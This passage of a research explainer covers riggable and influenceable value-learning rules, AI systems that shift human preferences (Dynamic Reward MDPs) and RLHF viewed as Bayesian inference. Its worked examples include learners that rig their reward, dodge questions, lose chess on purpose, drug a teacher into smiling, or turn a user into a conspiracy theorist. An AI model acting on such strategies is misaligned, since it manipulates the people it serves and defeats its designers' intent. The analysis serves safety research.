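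Uninfluenceable rules don't have this weakness. In the post's version, a ghost has already decided on the child's career and speaks through whichever parent the child asks. If the child finds the ghost's diary, the expected answer changes equally for both parents. The same would be true if the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand.

Giving a system one more ability can also make its rule riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a post that Armstrong and colleagues cite, describes a bot that earns reward for admitting users to the private part of a forum if they know the password. The bot's rule is uninfluenceable if it only checks what users type, or if it also asks them for the password. But the rule becomes riggable if the bot can send users any message, because it can then tell them the password while nominally asking for it, and collect the reward for admitting them.

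A more cautious rule isn't necessarily safer. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. It meets two guards, one who always tells the truth and one who always lies. Under one possible rule, the AI investigates which guard is truthful and, once it is 99% sure, asks that guard and adopts his answer. Suppose the AI is 98% sure that the red guard is truthful, expects him to say "cake", and finds death easier to provide. Reaching 99% would commit it to cake, so it does better to stop investigating, or to take control of the guard first and force him to say "death".

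A much cruder rule, asking a randomly chosen guard and believing the answer, is a proper learning process by the post's definition, because the AI can't influence the result. But half the time the AI would believe the liar. An uninfluenceable rule ensures that the AI learns some fact, but the designer still has to make sure it is the right one. Armstrong argues that observations alone can't determine which fact is right, because what people do or say doesn't establish what they prefer without some assumption linking the two.

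### When unriggable rules match uninfluenceable ones

Every uninfluenceable rule is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, their Theorem 4. For any rule that is unriggable under a given prior, there is a second rule, with its own set of environments and a prior over them, such that:

- the second prior gives every observation the same probability as the first, after any history and action;
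- both rules give the same average reward function e(h) after every complete history;
- the second rule is uninfluenceable.

The second set of environments can always be the set of all deterministic environments, where the learner's actions completely determine what it observes. A policy's value depends on the rule only through e(h), so the two rules also have the same optimal policies.

The proof works because there are usually many more environments than histories. With two possible actions, two possible observations and two time steps, there are 16 complete histories but 64 deterministic environments. This leaves plenty of freedom to choose a reward function for each environment so that the averages equal the required values.

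However, the reward functions can be strange. For the child with independent parents, Armstrong and colleagues give this assignment:

| What the parents would say | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D |
| One "banker", the other "doctor" | 0.5 R_B + 0.5 R_D |
| Both "doctor" | 1.5 R_D − 0.5 R_B |

When the mother says "banker", the father would be equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". The first two rows average to R_B, as the child's rule requires, but the first row subtracts half of R_D, something neither parent ever suggested. Using the ghost gives another equivalent with only two environments, but few designers would want to rely on it. Theorem 4 therefore covers the learner's expected results and behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that an unriggable rule tracks anything a person actually wants.

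### Turning a chess player into a loser

Unriggability restricts only averages, so it allows some obvious manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, whose side and reward function will be decided by a coin toss. On heads it plays White and earns 1 if White wins, and on tails it plays Black and earns 1 if Black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions but not the sides, so that it would earn 1 if its opponent wins.

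The agent has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward function for a White win whether or not it swaps, so the rule is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Against an equally strong opponent, and ignoring draws, an agent would average about 0.5 by trying to win but could score close to 1 by swapping and trying to lose. It will therefore swap, which reverses what the designer wanted.

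The swap changes which side comes with which reward function, but not how likely each reward function is. Checking only how often the learner reaches each conclusion would miss this.

Theorem 4 implies that an uninfluenceable rule can lead to the same behaviour. For example, a hidden fact could settle in advance which colour the agent should want to win, and the coin could always land to match that fact, taking any swap into account. Swapping would then change which side the agent plays, but not its reward function. The probabilities of all observations are the same as before, so the agent still swaps and then loses on purpose. The designer's complaint is now about what the agent did to its circumstances, which neither condition covers.

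### Giving up reward with certainty

Riggable rules can produce behaviour that is bad by every standard the learner might adopt. Suppose the child from the earlier example, who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", loses 1 point for asking the mother under either reward function.

| Scored by | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| R_B | 9 | 10 |
| R_D | 0 | 1 |

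Both reward functions give a higher score to asking the father. But the child ends up with R_B after asking the mother and R_D after asking the father, so it compares a score of 9 under R_B with a score of 1 under R_D and asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if, for every reward function the rule could reach, every possible outcome of the first scores lower than every possible outcome of the second.

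They prove that a learner with an unriggable rule never sacrifices reward with certainty when it follows its best policy. Their Theorem 7 adds that a rule is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy do so. A relabelling replaces the reward functions with new ones, preserving weighted averages and leaving the rest of the rule unchanged.

The proof constructs such a relabelling for any riggable rule. It starts from the last point in the run at which two actions, a and a′, lead to different average conclusions, and then chooses reward functions that all give 1 less for a than for a′. The average conclusion after a gives a reward of 1 for a and 2 for a′. The average conclusion after a′ gives −1 for a and 0 for a′. The learner therefore expects 1 from a and 0 from a′, so it takes a, even though every reward function it could end up with gives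 more for a′.

A riggable learner can still behave well under its present rewards, and Theorem 7 is compatible with this. If both careers gave a reward of 5.5 and asking either parent carried no penalty, the child would have no reason to prefer one parent's answer. The rule would still be riggable, and the child would have an incentive to rig it as soon as one career became easier. Good behaviour under the present rewards is therefore weak evidence that a rule is safe.

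### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues tested the child's rule in a simulation. The learner moves around a 4×3 grid, with money one square north of its starting square and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west of the start and the mother is two squares east. Taking the money earns 10 under R_B, and taking the stethoscope earns 1 under R_D. Each move subtracts 0.1 under either reward function, and the run ends when the learner takes an object or walks into a wall. The first parent the learner reaches determines its reward function. Unlike the child in the original example, the learner can also ask neither parent, in which case the rule gives R_B and R_D a probability of 50% each.

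The learners trained with Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each move is worth in each situation. Each set-up had 1,000 training runs. The paper compares the ordinary learner with a counterfactual one, which acts on what the mother would have said if the learner had gone straight to her. The paper treats the mother's answer as correct, so the "true" score below is the score by the reward function she would name.

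| What the learner believes about the parents | What the ordinary learner does | Its score by its own measure | Its true score | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| They answer independently, with even odds | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
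| They agree, with even odds on each career | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The learner in the first row asks a pointless question, since it already knows that the mother will say "banker". It asks because its rule makes it certain of R_B only after she has said so. As a result, it takes five moves to do a task that needs only one. Going straight north would score higher under both reward functions, so the learner is again sacrificing reward with certainty.

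The learner in the second row doesn't ask either parent. It can predict that either would say "doctor", after which it could earn no more than 1. As long as it doesn't ask, its rule stays at 50% for R_B, so taking the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by its own measure. If it had to ask a parent, it would end up with R_D whichever parent it chose. The rule is riggable here because the learner can avoid asking, and the default of 50% ignores what it already knows. As in the earlier example of a learner that plans and updates with different probabilities, this learner plans using a predicted answer that its rule leaves out.

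In the third row, the rule is unriggable, so the learner cannot favour the easier career. It asks the father because he is closer. Half the time he disagrees with the mother, and the learner then earns −0.3 by the correct reward function instead of 9.7 or 0.7. Its average true score is less than half its own estimate.

One can work out all these scores by hand from the distances on the grid. The training runs show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds these policies without being programmed to avoid questions or ask pointless ones, although it learned slowly in the case of independent parents. The experiment doesn't show how common such rules are in practice, since the researchers wrote the rule and the priors to produce each problem.

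### A learner that wrongly expects agreement

In the last row of the table, the rule is uninfluenceable and the learner does as well as possible. The following case, derived from the definitions and the grid, shows how much the learner's performance depends on the prior being right.

Suppose the learner is certain that the parents agree, but the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The learner asks the father, who is closer, and hears "doctor". It updates by Bayes' rule and becomes certain that both parents favour medicine. It takes the stethoscope and believes it has earned 0.7. The experiment counts the mother's answer as correct, so the learner has actually earned −0.3. Visiting her would have earned 9.5.

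Once this learner has heard from the father, it is certain what the mother would say, so it has no reason to visit her. If it played the same game every day, it would hear "doctor" every day. Its prior assigns probability zero to the true environment, yet it predicts its own observations perfectly, because asking only the father can never reveal that the parents disagree.

The learner's rule meets the definition of uninfluenceable because the definition refers to the learner's own prior, and the learner has no incentive to steer anything. But someone who knew the parents would see that its conclusion depends entirely on whom it asks, just as it does for the child with the riggable rule. If the mother had lived closer, the learner would have become equally certain of R_B. When a rule is uninfluenceable only relative to a false prior, the learner's own policy can therefore still determine its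 conclusion.

Giving disagreement a small positive probability may not be enough either. Suppose the designer tells the learner that the mother is right whenever the parents differ, and gives each kind of disagreement a probability of 1%. This rule is uninfluenceable, and its prior includes the truth. But the learner expects to earn about 5.09 by asking the father and acting on his answer, and 5.0 by walking to the mother. It still asks the father, hears "doctor" and takes the stethoscope, without asking the mother, whose answer could have corrected it. It would go to the mother only if it gave disagreement a total probability above about 3.6%.

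### What the prior could wash out towards

Convergence theorems describe how a learner approaches some truth. If the learning rule is uninfluenceable, that truth can be taken to be whatever η assigns to the actual environment. The learner may fail to reach it because it doesn't ask, misreads the answers, or has a prior that excludes the actual environment, but in each case we can still say what it got wrong.

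A riggable rule has no such fixed target, so its conclusion can become very stable while reflecting only the learner's behaviour. Suppose the child asks one parent a day for years, and the rule sets the probability of R_B to the share of "banker" answers so far. The mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor". A child who asks the mother on 70% of days will settle at 70%, and a child who asks only her will settle at 100%.

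A prior can wash out even when the learning rule can be steered in this way. Suppose the designer starts the count with ten imaginary "doctor" answers, to lean the child towards medicine. After 1,000 real answers, all from the mother, the probability of R_B is 1,000/1,010, or about 99%. The prior now has almost no effect, and the result depends almost entirely on whom the child chose to ask. Someone who checks only whether the prior still matters would pass this learner, although it has learned nothing about which career suits the child.

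More data and better questions can therefore help a learner whose rule is uninfluenceable, but they don't fix a riggable rule. To fix that, the designer has to change the rule so that it refers to something outside the learner's control.

### Whether a Bayesian learner can rig anything

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2020 that these problems don't arise in assistance games, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In such a game, a person and an AI system both try to maximize the person's reward function, which the system doesn't know at first. The game's definition fixes that reward function, so an optimal system must treat it as a fact to discover. Its beliefs then have the martingale property, and no policy that rigs the learning process is optimal.

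Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020) that the reward function itself can produce the same behaviour. For example, a reward function could reward a medical operation only if the patient consents. This seems legitimate to value, and a system could be certain of that reward function from the start. But a system that maximises it has a reason to talk patients into consenting. An onlooker couldn't distinguish this system from one that rigs its learning process, even though its every update is Bayesian.

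He also argued that Bayesian updating can make matters worse when the system starts with false assumptions about people. Suppose a person would refuse heroin if asked beforehand, but would ask for more after being forced to take it. A system that assumes people know and report their own reward function has to find one that explains both answers. One such function rewards giving heroin whenever the system forces the drug on the person before asking. The system then concludes that it should force the drug on people, even though no part of it is deceiving another.

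Shah answered that he had meant only that an optimal policy for an assistance game won't rig the learning process relative to that game's prior. He agreed that a bad prior or update rule would still cause trouble, but expected it to arise in other ways. Armstrong accepted that he had misunderstood, and restated his own point that starting at even odds on cake and death and updating on what the programmer says looks like a prior with an update rule, but is entirely riggable.

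The two positions are compatible. Shah's guarantee and uninfluenceability are both relative to the learner's prior, so the learner that wrongly expects the parents to agree satisfies both and still reaches the wrong conclusion. The remaining disagreement is about what designers will build. A comment on an earlier post, *Uninfluenceable agents*, imagines that optimists about value learning, such as Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, would reply that of course the initial state should determine what the system learns.

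A learning rule is uninfluenceable if the designer specifies how a person's fixed values cause their answers and leaves the rest to Bayes' rule. The hard part is then specifying this observation model. If the designer instead writes directly how each answer should change the reward function, as in the child's case, the rule may be influenceable. This second approach is tempting because it doesn't require a theory of why people answer as they do.

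### Whether uninfluenceability is the right property

A long comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* goes further. Its writer, who also works on mathematical safety properties, welcomes the general approach but thinks the paper's route is probably a dead end. The main example is a reward function that measures how much the human teacher smiles. Suppose the learning rule gives this reward function probability one after every history. Nothing the system does can change that, so the rule is unriggable. It is also uninfluenceable, because η can give the same reward function in every environment. Yet the system still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher into smiling.

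The example is correct, and it shows the limits of uninfluenceability. An uninfluenceable learning rule prevents the system from influencing which reward function it learns, but the system can still manipulate whatever that function measures. Such a rule also might not learn anything, since the smile-measuring rule ignores all evidence. Uninfluenceability is only one of several things that have to go right for a prior to wash out, but it is worth checking because without it the learner may have nothing to converge to.

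To fix this, the writer proposes adding constraints that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment, as some causal influence diagrams do. More generally, the writer recommends looking for useful constraints on the environment before turning to the learner's assumptions about it. This would help where a designer controls how the system communicates with people. For instance, the forum bot could ask for a password through a fixed form that doesn't let the bot write its own messages.

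The commenter also warns that if the reward function can plainly be influenced in the real environment, a learner that assumes it can't may have strange beliefs that lead to unsafe or wasteful behaviour. The commenter tried to construct a simple example but couldn't find one that clarified the matter. The learner that wrongly expects the parents to agree is a mild example, since its rule counts as uninfluenceable only because of its false belief. Nobody in the thread replied to the comment.

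Another commenter suggested that it would be better for a system not to want to manipulate its learning process than to be unable to. This would be a stronger safeguard if someone could build such a system. But the wish to manipulate arises because some reward functions are easier to maximise than others, and that difference is hard to remove. True human values are complex and difficult to maximise, according to a reply in the thread, while many other values are much easier. A learner with a riggable rule will therefore tend to move away from what people want.

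Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a rule people can modify during the run will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who insists on an unriggable rule has to specify a great deal rigorously in advance. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent". The researchers suggest looking for compromise rules that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change. One could measure how close a rule is to unriggable by how much the learner gains from steering, such as the 0.9 points that the child gained when the parents' chances of saying "banker" were 55% and 45%.

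### Tests for a steerable rule

The definition of unriggability suggests a direct test. For each action open to the learner, a judge can calculate the average conclusion that the learner expects to reach, using the learner's own prior. The gridworld priors give these results:

| What the learner believes about the parents | Expected probability of R_B after asking the mother | After asking the father | After asking nobody |
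|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both will say "doctor" | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| They answer independently, with even odds | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| They agree, with even odds on each career | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Any difference within a row means the rule is riggable. The comparison has to include doing nothing, because otherwise the second row would look safe. It also has to cover later points in the run, because a diary or a chance remark could make the averages differ.

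The last two rows are identical, so the judge can't tell from averages whether an unriggable rule is influenceable. The judge has to check, case by case, whether the learner would have reached the same conclusion if it had asked the other parent in the same world. With independent parents, it would have reached a different conclusion half the time, and the chess player that swaps would have done so every time. This comparison works when the rule ends in certainty, as it does in these examples. Otherwise, two learners may differ only because one asked a more informative question.

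A judge who can't inspect the learner's prior can offer it free answers. A Bayesian learner that aims at a fixed fact never expects to do worse by hearing an answer that has no other effects, so refusing one is a warning sign. The learner that believes both parents will say "doctor" would give up as many as 4 points to avoid hearing their answer, since it expects 4.9 points without it and 0.9 with it. A learner that has stopped asking only because it loses points for each question would accept a free answer. Giving up points for an answer that the learner can already predict with certainty is another warning sign.

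None of these tests detects a false belief that the sources agree, because the learner passes them all when judged by its own beliefs. To detect one, the judge has to ask both sources the same question. If they disagree about 10% of people, checking 50 people will reveal at least one disagreement more than 99% of the time. If they disagree about 2%, the judge has to check roughly 150 people for a 95% chance of finding one.

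## Checking whether the learner changes the values themselves

All the checks so far assume that the person's values stay fixed while the learner investigates them. But people often come to like what they are used to, and a learner can decide much of what they get used to. Take a person who prefers folk to jazz. If the learner words a question to favour jazz, the person may say "jazz" while still preferring folk. If it instead plays jazz every evening for a month, the person may say "jazz" because they now prefer it. The second answer is honest, so asking a more neutral question won't change it back to "folk".

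### A taste that grows when the learner serves it

Write θ for a person's taste for jazz over folk, on a scale from 0 to 1. Above 0.5 they prefer jazz, and below it they prefer folk. An evening of jazz moves θ halfway to 1, and an evening of folk moves it halfway to 0:

jazz: θ → ½(1 + θ)  folk: θ → ½θ

The rule comes from a cooking game in which doing a task makes the player enjoy it more. The game appears in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024).

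Suppose the person starts at 0.4, a slight preference for folk. Each evening an assistant plays the kind of music it thinks they prefer, then asks neutrally which kind they like better. The person's answer matches their current preference 80% of the time. The assistant's observation model also uses 80% but assumes that the preference never changes.

| Evenings so far | Taste for jazz if the assistant always plays jazz | Taste for jazz if it always plays folk |
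|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

A single evening makes the person prefer whatever the assistant played. Each answer therefore supports the assistant's current favourite with probability 0.8, as in the earlier example of framed questions. An assistant that starts at 60% for jazz has a 1/4 chance of ever crossing to the folk side, and from there a 1/4 chance of ever crossing back. Its probability a of ending certain of jazz satisfies a = 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 × a, so a is 80%. An assistant that starts at 40% for jazz has an 80% chance of ending certain of folk. The person's original taste doesn't affect either figure. If the music had no effect on taste, both assistants would become certain of folk.

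This assistant's prior was wrong on the first evening, but its own choices then changed the person's taste. By the time it is certain that the person prefers jazz, they really do, and would say so to anyone who asked. The framed learner, by contrast, could end up certain of something false.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a more realistic system of this kind. Their recommender assumes fixed preferences, while its users' preferences drift towards whatever it recommends. Under certain conditions it still learns the users' preferences correctly. But the less it explores, the more it can polarise its users, so a recommender's accuracy doesn't show that it left their preferences unchanged.

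Tastes don't always grow with exposure. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) cites evidence that people soon get bored with very similar content. If hearing jazz every evening bored the person, their honest answers would start to count against the assistant's prior.

### Four possible targets

When a person's values can change, at least four sets of values could count as the truth the learner should approach: those the person had at the start, those they have now, those they will have at the end, or those they would have had without the learner.

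Current values are the easiest to learn. An assistant that knew how music changes taste could keep track of a user's current taste even as its own choices changed it, since every answer is evidence about that taste.

Evidence about a person's initial values fades over time, even though those values are a fixed fact. In the example, the first evening of music already determines which kind the person prefers, so later answers reveal nothing about where they started, and the assistant has to ask before it starts playing music. More detailed answers would help only for a while, because each evening halves the gap between two people's values, whichever music the assistant plays. Two people who start at 0.4 and 0.1 differ by 0.3 at first, but by only about 0.0003 after ten evenings. The total information about the starting point stays bounded however long the assistant keeps asking, so a prior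 over initial values need not wash out.

A person's final values depend on the learner's policy, so aiming at them raises the same problem as a riggable rule. The values the person would have had without the learner don't depend on its policy, but nobody can observe them once the learner has served that person. A judge can only estimate them from similar people the learner hasn't served.

### Dynamic Reward MDPs

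A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of sequential choice in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues define a Dynamic Reward MDP as a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions and Θ is the set of conditions the person's mind can be in. The transition function

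T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). The parameter θ covers anything that affects how the person judges an action, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences.

One step can therefore get several scores, including scores from versions of the person who don't exist at the time. Treating θ as part of the state would allow one reward function for everything, but Carroll and colleagues argue that this means either judging each step by the person's values at that moment, without defending the choice, or leaving open which version's score should count.

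Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two Bobs score each step as follows:

| Action | Score from natural Bob | Score from influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Now take ten steps, starting with natural Bob. The better policy depends on which Bob does the scoring.

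| Who scores each step | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

In the first row, the system loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each of the other nine. Over n steps it scores 100n − 200 by converting Bob and 10n by leaving him alone, so converting him scores higher when n is three or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic settings with two reward functions and a switch that can't be undone. If the person's average score after the switch can be higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the switch.

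No policy is best by both Bobs' standards, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. Their second example, with the same numbers and transitions, challenges the idea that a system should side with natural Bob because it should always respect the uninfluenced self. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. When tired, she hates nudges, but when energised she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana, yet no rule based only on these numbers and transitions can do both. A fuller description might separate the two cases, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant.

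Someone could also defend the first row by arguing that, if the scores are right, Bob is better off converted. This assumes that scores from different selves are on a common scale and can meaningfully be added. Carroll and colleagues give a case where adding them favours influence even though both selves prefer inaction at every step. One self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the other scores them at 25 and 20. Because the second self gives higher scores to both, a system that maximises the total will create that self and keep it in place until the last step. Over ten steps this scores 185, against 50 for inaction.

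### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. Each is a different answer to the question of whose values count.

| Notion | Whose values judge a step | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Rewards the system for moving people into states that give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even in a single step |
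| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock those values in, or make the person miserable in pursuit of them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving those values, and still allows some harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the system must not alter how their values develop | Often permits little except inaction |
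| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and still allows influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | Those of one self that the designer picks | Needs a defensible choice, and can still push the person away from that self |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Initial reward can still give a system a motive to influence people, though it sounds like the safest way to remove one. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system will keep him one, even if he later comes to his senses by chance. The system can also change the values it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even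 though his later self scores every step at −10. Natural shifts reward does the same, because without the system Derek would have kept his ambition and never acted on it.

A system with a myopic reward, which looks only one step ahead, serves clickbait because a misleading headline gets a click now, even though it makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that looks further ahead avoids the headline. Shortening the horizon protects Bob but not this user, so no horizon is safe for every kind of influence.

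ParetoUD takes its name from Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among such policies, ParetoUD picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. This can permit useful influence. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every possible Taylor ranks staying stuck last, so ParetoUD lets the system encourage either career. But for Bob and Diana it permits only inaction, because natural Bob and tired Diana each object to anything else, which protects Bob but also leaves Diana on the couch.

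A judge can often tell which notion a system uses by when its feedback arrives, even if the designer never chose one. Carroll and colleagues link real-time reward to recommenders that maximise clicks over time, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. A system that learns a person's reward function once and then optimises it for months is closer to initial reward. The music assistant aims each evening to satisfy the taste it predicts, and the change in the person is an unplanned side effect. Carroll and colleagues count such side effects as influence too, because they compare how the person's values develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing.

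### A failure of learning, or a legitimate change

The music assistant seems to have failed to learn. On the first evening, the person slightly preferred folk. The assistant's prior was wrong about this, and no later answer corrected it. An assistant with the opposite prior would probably have turned the same person into a folk lover, so the music assistant's conclusion depended more on its prior than on the person's initial taste.

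But arguably nothing went wrong, since the person heard a lot of jazz, came to love it and now gets what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on psychology and economics to argue that people construct preferences through experience instead of merely revealing them. It reviews findings that choosing something can make people value it more, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Someone at 0.4 may have had no settled preference. If so, there was no fact for the assistant's prior to get wrong, and the prior worked more like a friend's suggestion than a mistaken belief.

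The first reading gains support if the person had consistently chosen folk for months before the assistant arrived, if the assistant had made folk unavailable, or if the person objected on learning how their taste had changed. The second gains support if the person's earlier answers wavered, if they still chose jazz after hearing plenty of both kinds of music, or if they knew about the influence and could have limited it. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows in a mathematical model that users who know about a recommender's influence can prevent or restrict unwanted shifts in their opinions by consuming less, and still benefit from the content.

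The person's approval afterwards is weak evidence, since influenced Bob approves too. Their disapproval beforehand isn't conclusive either, because tired Diana disapproves of something she may be glad of later. How the change came about is more useful evidence, particularly whether the person had accurate information and a real chance to refuse. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express a preference about being changed in a particular way. They suggest extending it so that reward functions can also score the change from one self to another.

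Some apparent changes in people's values may just be noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements vary over time, and notes that the right response depends on the cause. If someone has legitimately changed their mind, it may be appropriate to give some of their answers more weight than others, whereas random variation calls for methods that tolerate noise. A system that mistakes noise for change will adjust to every random fluctuation, and if it dismisses real changes as noise, it will hold people to views they have abandoned.

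That second mistake can do harm. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. In the simulations of *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), tying systems more closely to people's past preferences consistently lowered the population's utility, though faster updating might offset part of the loss. This is a reason not to make initial values the default target, but it doesn't establish that current values are the right target, because measuring utility already requires deciding whose values count.

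Kanwal and Tran propose judging the whole path that a person's values take. They want the path to stay coherent and grounded in good information, have the person's considered endorsement, keep manipulation within bounds and leave the person more capable. These conditions would distinguish Bob from Diana better than a score from any one of a person's selves does. Someone still has to decide how much influence is too much, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula can avoid such decisions. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

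### Measuring how far values have moved

The music assistant passes most of the earlier tests. Its forecasts are accurate once it settles, and rewording its questions barely changes the answers. Fresh runs from different priors produce conflicting conclusions, but the same happens with a learner that misreads framed answers. A judge can tell the two apart by having someone else ask the person a neutral question afterwards. The person's original preference should reappear if the learner only influenced the answers, but the person will confirm the learner's conclusion if it changed the preference.

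To measure the change itself, a judge has to vary what the learner does for people. Suppose the judge randomly assigns 100 people to evenings of jazz and another 100 to evenings of folk. Under the rule in the example, about 80 people in the first group and 20 in the second would then name jazz as their preference. A third group, without the assistant, would show how tastes develop on their own. This group should get the same questions as the others, because asking about a preference can help to form it, as Kanwal and Tran note. Because the experiment deliberately influences people, it needs their consent and suits music better than politics.

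The judge should follow the same people over time. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and Ferragina, 2026) reports simulations of recommenders using data from online shops and music streaming. Comparing people at a single point in time suggested that those who followed more recommendations consumed a wider variety of things. But when the researchers held the rate of following recommendations fixed and let time pass, each person's variety shrank under every recommender tested. The simulations measured consumption, which can narrow without any change in values, but measuring values only once could mislead in the same way.

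A follow-up after the assistant stops choosing the music can show whether the new taste lasts without it. If the person goes back to folk, the assistant was probably maintaining the preference it reported finding. This doesn't settle whether the change was legitimate, since Diana would also lose her enthusiasm for exercise if the nudges stopped.

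## Checking language models trained on preferences over their own outputs

Developers commonly teach chat models what people want through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps:

1. A language model writes several responses to each of many prompts.
2. Raters, who may be people or another language model, choose the responses they prefer.
3. A reward model learns to score responses so that the scores predict the raters' choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula from the example of student work.
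4. The developer trains the language model to write responses with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the initial model.

The reward model and the language model together form a value learner. The reward model estimates what people want, and the language model acts on those estimates. The language model also writes the responses that raters compare, so it determines which comparisons they can make. If it never writes a certain kind of good answer, no rater can choose that kind.

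### The initial model as a prior

Write π₀(x) for the probability that the initial model gives response x, π(x) for the trained model's probability, and r(x) for the reward. Step 4 then maximises

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

where the average is over the trained model's responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the model has moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best model under this objective is

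π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the initial model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that researchers who treat control as a kind of inference already knew the result.

Suppose an assistant can write a brief report or a thorough one, and raters prefer the thorough one 88% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that preference rate corresponds to a reward gap of 2, so training multiplies the odds that the assistant writes a thorough report by exp(2/β).

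| Penalty β | Factor | Thorough reports if the initial model wrote 10% | Thorough reports if it wrote 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 23% | 73% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 45% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 86% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 485 million | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Additional evidence affects RLHF differently from Bayesian updating. A Bayesian learner multiplies its odds again with every answer, so the prior washes out. In RLHF, a million comparisons estimate the reward gap more accurately than a thousand, but the gap is still 2 and the factor is still exp(2/β). How much of the initial model the penalty preserves therefore depends on the developer's choice of β, not on the amount of feedback. If the developer takes the trained model as a new starting point and repeats step 4 with the same reward model, the factor applies a second time, even without new feedback.

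Another difference is that π₀ assigns probabilities to texts, while a value learner's prior assigns them to hypotheses about a person. A model that writes thorough reports 45% of the time need not be 45% confident that people want them. Training also may not reach the optimum in the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance.

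The formula takes the reward function as given, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, and this is its most serious gap for judging a value learner. In practice, the reward function comes from comparisons between responses that the initial model wrote. The initial model can therefore affect the result through the evidence as well as through the penalty, and weakening the penalty doesn't reduce the model's effect on the evidence.

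### When the better answers carry a bias

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, test this effect on the evidence. They prepared a 7-billion-parameter language model so that its better answers also mentioned "AI" often, an irrelevant habit, while its answers without the habit tended to be unhelpful or harmful. This pattern appeared mainly when the prompt contained one common phrase. They then trained the model with ordinary RLHF. GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst of each four became a training pair.

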